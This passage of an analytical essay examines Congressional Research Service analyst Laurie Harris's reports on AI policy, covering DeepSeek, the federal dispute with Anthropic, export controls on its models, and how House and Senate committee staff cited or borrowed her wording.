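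Harris cites changes at two government institutes as evidence. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its work on bias and freedom of speech. In the United States, NIST reportedly removed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills listed in its agreements with outside scientists who worked with its safety institute. The NIST change is notable for Congress, which had directed the agency to write the national risk framework, but Harris mentions it only in the last sentence of a section on international cooperation. She doesn't discuss its effects or suggest that Congress look into it. The report includes the option of writing NIST's safety institute into law, which Harris presents as a way to support AI development "without additional restrictions".

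Harris devotes one sentence to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Harris writes that the technical challenges "remain" whatever approach Congress takes, and that researchers are still working on reliable solutions, stating this as fact rather than attributing it to stakeholders. Existential risk comes up only in a quotation from a Stanford report by Florence G'sell, who warned that governments cannot wait for complete information because they might then act too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk". The report does not explain what might happen if powerful systems pursued the wrong goals, and none of its options for Congress directly addresses alignment or existential risk.

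### Omissions and later events

The 2025 report excludes computer chips, data centers and related export controls, and refers readers to a brief by Ling Zhu. CRS divides work among specialists, and in November 2026 it listed ten products on AI infrastructure, none of them by Harris. Still, the report left out one of the government's strongest powers over AI. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, not just the chips that run them. A reader who relied on the report would not have expected this.

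Ten days earlier Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Observers disagreed about how much this changed policy. The law firm Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* contrasted the order with the administration's earlier laissez-faire approach. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as a retreat from a brief interest in licensing, by an administration with little desire to regulate the industry. Jaikaran and colleagues thought the order broadly continued the existing reliance on voluntary measures. If so, Harris's account of federal policy was still mostly right, although the order on Anthropic's models was mandatory.

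The section on the states is more out of date. Its most prominent example of a law for the largest models is a California bill on safety testing that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A narrower California law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. In March 2026 Trump asked Congress for a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft bill that covers transparency and security testing for frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Harris's main finding, that Congress had passed no broad law, was still true in September. In the NPR story *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel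 (2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI but might not do it quickly.

### DeepSeek and the language of a race

Four weeks after the report on regulation, CRS published a brief by Harris on the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose chatbot had become the most downloaded free app on Apple's American store in January 2025. The brief's title, *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), presents the race as a fact, but in the text Harris writes more carefully of growing interest in who is "winning" a "purported 'AI race'".

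In the brief, Harris is skeptical of DeepSeek's claims. The company reported training its V3 model for less than $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia chips, while one estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 was $79 million. Harris notes that DeepSeek's figure may cover only the rental cost of the chips, and that American companies had already demonstrated some of the same techniques. DeepSeek said it had used H800s, slower chips that Nvidia released after the United States restricted exports of the company's best ones. So people argued over whether export controls had slowed Chinese developers or pushed them to become more efficient.

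The competition with China also changes what transparency and safety mean. In the 2021 survey, transparency meant that people could find out how an AI system had reached a decision about them. Here it concerns whether DeepSeek trained its models on ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI claimed, and whether those models censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. On safety, researchers had found that DeepSeek's R1 model failed to block harmful requests. Harris adds that hackers had reportedly misused an American model too, using Google's Gemini in attacks on the United States.

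Harris cites legislation that would ban DeepSeek's models from government devices. In the closing paragraph, Harris suggests that the United States work with allies on AI that supports "U.S. national security priorities", and names ethical and transparent development, investment, innovation, secure deployment and competitiveness as central to the debate. Harris does not repeat the warning about a race to the bottom from a month earlier.

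### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the federal government came into conflict with Anthropic, which had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. The company wanted to rule out the use of its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts.

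Harris and Clare Y. Cho, a CRS specialist in business policy, wrote the first version of the brief *Federal Government and Anthropic* (IF13217), dated May 5, 2026. They treated the dispute mainly as an issue of innovation and competition, while their colleague Kelley Sayler covered autonomous weapons separately. Harris and Cho were cautious about the financial damage to Anthropic. The contract was small compared with the company's annualized revenue of more than $30 billion, but the company might suffer if other customers or investors left. Claude had also become the most popular free app on Apple's American store the day after Trump's order.

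The outside opinions in the brief are less balanced. Trade groups, former defense officials and Microsoft all criticize the government, and nobody explains why the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's conditions. The Pentagon argued that it should be able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The imbalance may be due to the topic, because people who worry about innovation were likely to oppose the designation. But a member of Congress who wanted to weigh the two sides would need to find the Pentagon's argument elsewhere.

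CRS had revised the brief substantially by October 14. The table compares the closing parts of the two versions.

| | May 5, 2026 | October 14, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible legislation on sensitive uses such as public surveillance | Clarify "privacy and security considerations" | Clarify "safety and security considerations" |
| Possible legislation on AI generally | None | An approach that "balances safety, national security, and innovation" |
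| Reason to wait | Courts may settle whether the government acted legally | The two sides may reach an agreement, or there may be more legal action |
| Number of closing questions | Six | Five |
| Question about companies' revenue | Asks about "certain types of government actions" | Adds the example of restricting access to specific models |
| Question about government services | Asks whether losing Claude could make them less reliable | Removed |
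| Question about other AI companies | Refers to a global "AI race" | Refers to "international competition to lead in AI development" |

The most important change in the October version of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) is a new option for regulating AI as a whole, which the May version lacked. Harris's 2025 report had described safety, security and innovation as three approaches that Congress might combine, and the new option suggests legislation that "balances" them. However, the brief says only that Congress "may" consider such legislation, and the word "balances" gives lawmakers no guidance for cases where the three aims conflict.

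Safety also became more prominent elsewhere in the brief. A sentence about the limitations of frontier models now ends "particularly regarding safety risks", and the revision dropped a remark that AI still struggled with complex reasoning. But it did not strengthen every safety point, since the question it removed was about government decisions that affect people's rights or safety. It also dropped the word "privacy" from the suggested legislation, but kept public surveillance, which is largely a privacy issue, as the example.

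Events probably explain much of this. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from June 12 to June 30. Officials feared that hostile actors could bypass the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026), so a model's safety had itself become a reason for government action. On August 27 a federal judge in California struck down one of the Pentagon's two designations, and on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. After these rulings, Congress no longer had the same reason to wait for the courts. The rulings cannot explain the option of a balanced approach, because it was already in a version that CRS released on July 31, according to MeriTalk.

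CRS credits the current version to "Laurie Harris et al.", so more people had also joined Harris and Cho. They may have included a lawyer, since the October text has a new section on the lawsuits. Any of the authors, or a reviewer, could have replaced "privacy" with "safety" or removed the "AI race". The authors may have cut the question about government services simply to fit the new material on export controls and court rulings into a format of about two pages.

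## Where the reports have been cited

Before a hearing, committee staff usually write a memo for members on the witnesses, the background and possible questions. Many of these memos have footnotes, so a reader can see which parts came from Harris's reports.

### The December 2023 memo

The best-documented case is *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an 11-page memo that the House Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican majority staff wrote for a hearing on December 13 of that year. The staff opened the overview with a definition of AI that they quoted from Harris's 2021 survey and credited to CRS. They cited the survey again for a short history of the field, describing how work began in the 1940s and 1950s and sped up in the last decade because of more funding, more data and better hardware.

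To describe Biden's six-week-old executive order, the staff used the report by Harris and Jaikaran, published less than four weeks before the hearing. The staff took the counts of federal entities and required actions from the report and listed the same eight policy areas in the same order. They also cited the order itself, but it is long and includes no count of its requirements.

Three of the memo's 66 footnotes cite Harris, all in the first three pages. Another cites CRS's primer on generative AI and data privacy to explain how chatbots imitate human writing. Harris is now a co-author of that primer, but the memo credits the May 2023 version to Kristen Busch.

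The staff listed AI's risks as data privacy, a lack of transparency, bias or misuse, and cybersecurity, but gave no source. Harris's 2021 summary also mentions bias and unexplained decisions, but not privacy, which the staff put first. Privacy was one of the committee's own concerns, and later in the memo the staff argued that the lack of a national privacy law confuses consumers and holds back AI developers. The hearing's stated aim was to discuss how to balance AI's risks against the need to stay ahead of China in innovation, for which the staff cited one of the committee's earlier hearings.

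So the staff took a definition, some history and an inventory from Harris, and mostly framed the issue themselves. This makes sense for a majority staff with its own agenda, because a neutral source is most useful for statements that no member will dispute. Harris had adapted the definition from an October 2016 report by the White House science office under President Obama, according to a footnote in the Congressional Research Service survey. The Republican staff may never have noticed, but they probably found the definition easier to use under CRS's name than under that of the Obama White House.

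It is less clear why the staff used the 2021 survey when Harris's second one had been out for four months. The Congressional Research Service survey of August 2023 defines AI in nearly the same words, so the older definition was no worse, and the older survey is much longer. The staff may also have copied the footnotes from an earlier memo. Committees do reuse text, and several sentences on customer service and malware from the December memo reappear almost unchanged in a 2025 memo by the same committee's staff. But the newer survey would have helped with at least one topic, the danger that AI could help people make biological weapons. The staff relied on a Harvard research center and an arms control group for that instead.

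### Borrowed wording in a 2024 charter

Eight weeks later, staff of another committee used more of Harris's work but cited less of what they used. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024) is a hearing charter, the committee's name for a hearing memo. The hearing, on February 6, 2024, was largely about giving researchers access to computing power and data. The staff did not need Harris for a definition of AI because they could use the one in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which their committee had led. They cited Harris and Jaikaran once, for a general description of Biden's order. The further reading list at the end begins with Harris's 2021 survey and 2017 brief, ahead of an introduction to AI by IBM.

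The charter's passage on the benefits and problems of AI has no footnote, but it closely follows the summary of the 2021 survey.

| Harris's 2021 summary | The 2024 charter |
|---|---|
| AI "holds potential benefits" but also "challenges and pitfalls" | AI "presents many benefits" but also "challenges and pitfalls" |
| AI can speed up data processing, provide insights and improve complex systems | Kept |
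| AI can support human decisions and make dangerous jobs safer | Left out |
| AI "may perpetuate or amplify bias" | Kept word for word |
| AI may be unable to explain its decisions fully | Left out |
| AI often depends on vast datasets that are not widely accessible | Kept, with privacy concerns as the reason |
| Stakeholders doubt that there are enough skilled workers | Now a flat statement that a shortage of workers is slowing AI |
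| Stakeholders doubt that current laws are adequate | Left out |
| Some people want to slow AI down, and others want the government to support it | Left out |

A later sentence, on what Congress is discussing, also follows Harris's, covering trustworthiness, bias, ethics, jobs and research spending in the same order. Like Harris, the charter uses "can" for benefits and "may" for bias. The staff are very unlikely to have arrived at all this independently, especially as they recommended the survey to members.

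Some of Harris's framing reached members of Congress in this case, though staff had changed it. They kept the points about data and skilled workers, which suited a hearing on research resources. They dropped the black box problem, the doubts about current law and the dispute over slowing AI, which were the parts of the summary most likely to lead a reader toward regulation. The charter cites Harris only once, for the report on the executive order, but it draws much more on the 2021 survey, which it does not cite.

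### Later hearings and other official reports

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Communications and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2025), a memo for a hearing on June 4, cites Harris twice in 36 footnotes. The majority staff used the 2017 brief for a list of categories of "current" AI, such as machine learning, robotics and natural language processing. The brief was more than seven years old by then, but the list is general enough that its age did little harm. It does not include generative AI, which the staff explained using a page from IBM.

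The staff's use of the 2023 survey is more questionable. They cited it for the claim that "significant recent advancements" in generative AI have led to faster data processing, new insights, better performance on complex tasks and support for human decisions. But Harris was describing the benefits of AI in general, and had already listed them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

The memo also leaves out the warnings that Harris paired with these benefits in both surveys. It discusses some risks later, including cyberattacks that use AI and bias in content moderation, but cites other sources for them. A member who looked only at the citations would think Harris's survey was more optimistic than it is.

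In September 2025, the House Oversight Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation held a hearing on the future of AI. The Congressional Research Service published Harris's 2025 report on regulation the same day, so it could not have influenced the subcommittee's memo for the hearing, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). The memo is one page long and has no footnotes, and its background section is one sentence about efficiency and waste. Staff could have used the report at the hearing itself, but it is unclear whether they read it.

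Committees also write reports to explain a bill to the rest of their chamber. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-Wide Deployment* (2024) explains a bill that would make federal agencies assess and monitor the AI they buy. Its section on why the bill is needed cites the consulting firm Deloitte, several news organizations and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. It does not cite CRS, although Harris had written about much of this subject.

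The committee used examples of harm to make its case for the bill. In one, patients in severe pain were wrongly refused painkillers because of an AI system. In another, an immigration court denied asylum to an Afghan refugee after a translation tool made mistakes. A CRS report that sets out several options without recommending one is probably less useful for this purpose than a news story about a single victim.

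The House task force on AI published a much broader report in December 2024, with 85 recommendations and an appendix on the difficulty of defining AI. Harris had explained that difficulty to Congress in 2021. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarizes the report section by section and does not mention CRS. Such summaries normally skip footnotes, so we can infer little from this one about whether the task force drew on Harris.

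### Readers outside Congress

Gary Price posted an excerpt from the 2021 Congressional Research Service survey on the library news site infoDOCKET on May 25, six days after its publication. Charles W. Bailey, Jr. linked to the survey on a blog about digital scholarship the next day. The Digital Government Hub, an online resource library, also lists the survey, with a short description that gives both benefits and risks. An archive at George Washington University keeps a copy of the 2017 Congressional Research Service brief. These listings make the documents easier to find, but they don't show who read them or why.

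MeriTalk covered the brief on Anthropic more fully, in a long August 2026 article about the version CRS released on July 31. The article repeated the brief's concern that government action against Anthropic could reduce competition in AI, described the options for Congress, and noted that CRS had not endorsed any of them. It also gave the Pentagon's side of the dispute. It credited everything to CRS and did not name Harris or the other authors, so a search for Harris's name would not find it.

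### The limits of counting citations

Much of the help that the Congressional Research Service gives Congress, such as phone calls and confidential memos, doesn't show up in citations. It also offers videos on AI, including a question-and-answer session on the use of AI in biology. A staffer who learned something in one of these ways might have nothing to cite.

Some footnotes are also hard to find. The Government Publishing Office's text version of a June 2023 House Science hearing lists a charter in its table of contents, but in place of the charter it has only a note that the graphics are not available. A search of that text for "Congressional Research Service" will miss any citations in the charter's footnotes.

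Counting citations can also overstate Harris's influence. The December 2023 memo credits CRS with a definition that came from the White House. If staff copy footnotes from old memos, one decision to cite a report can produce several citations over the years. Nobody outside the committee can tell whether anyone reread the 2017 brief in 2025.

All of these citations support background material rather than a choice between policies, so none shows that anyone changed their mind. A committee that adopted one of Harris's options in a bill and credited CRS would provide stronger evidence. Even then, the idea might have come from someone else, because many of the options Harris lists are other people's proposals, such as Sam Altman's for licensing.

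Similar language is also weak evidence of influence, unless it is as close as in the 2024 charter. Harris wrote in 2017 of "crafting a balance" between reducing risks and allowing innovation. At the June 2023 hearing Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said that regulation might be necessary but that Congress "must strike a balance that allows for innovation". The Republican staff of Energy and Commerce asked in their December memo how lawmakers could balance innovation with consumer protection. Lofgren and the staff could have taken this language from CRS, but politicians talk this way about most new technologies. Congress also influences Harris, who writes about what it is already debating. The 2023 survey quotes congressional testimony and counts members' bills.
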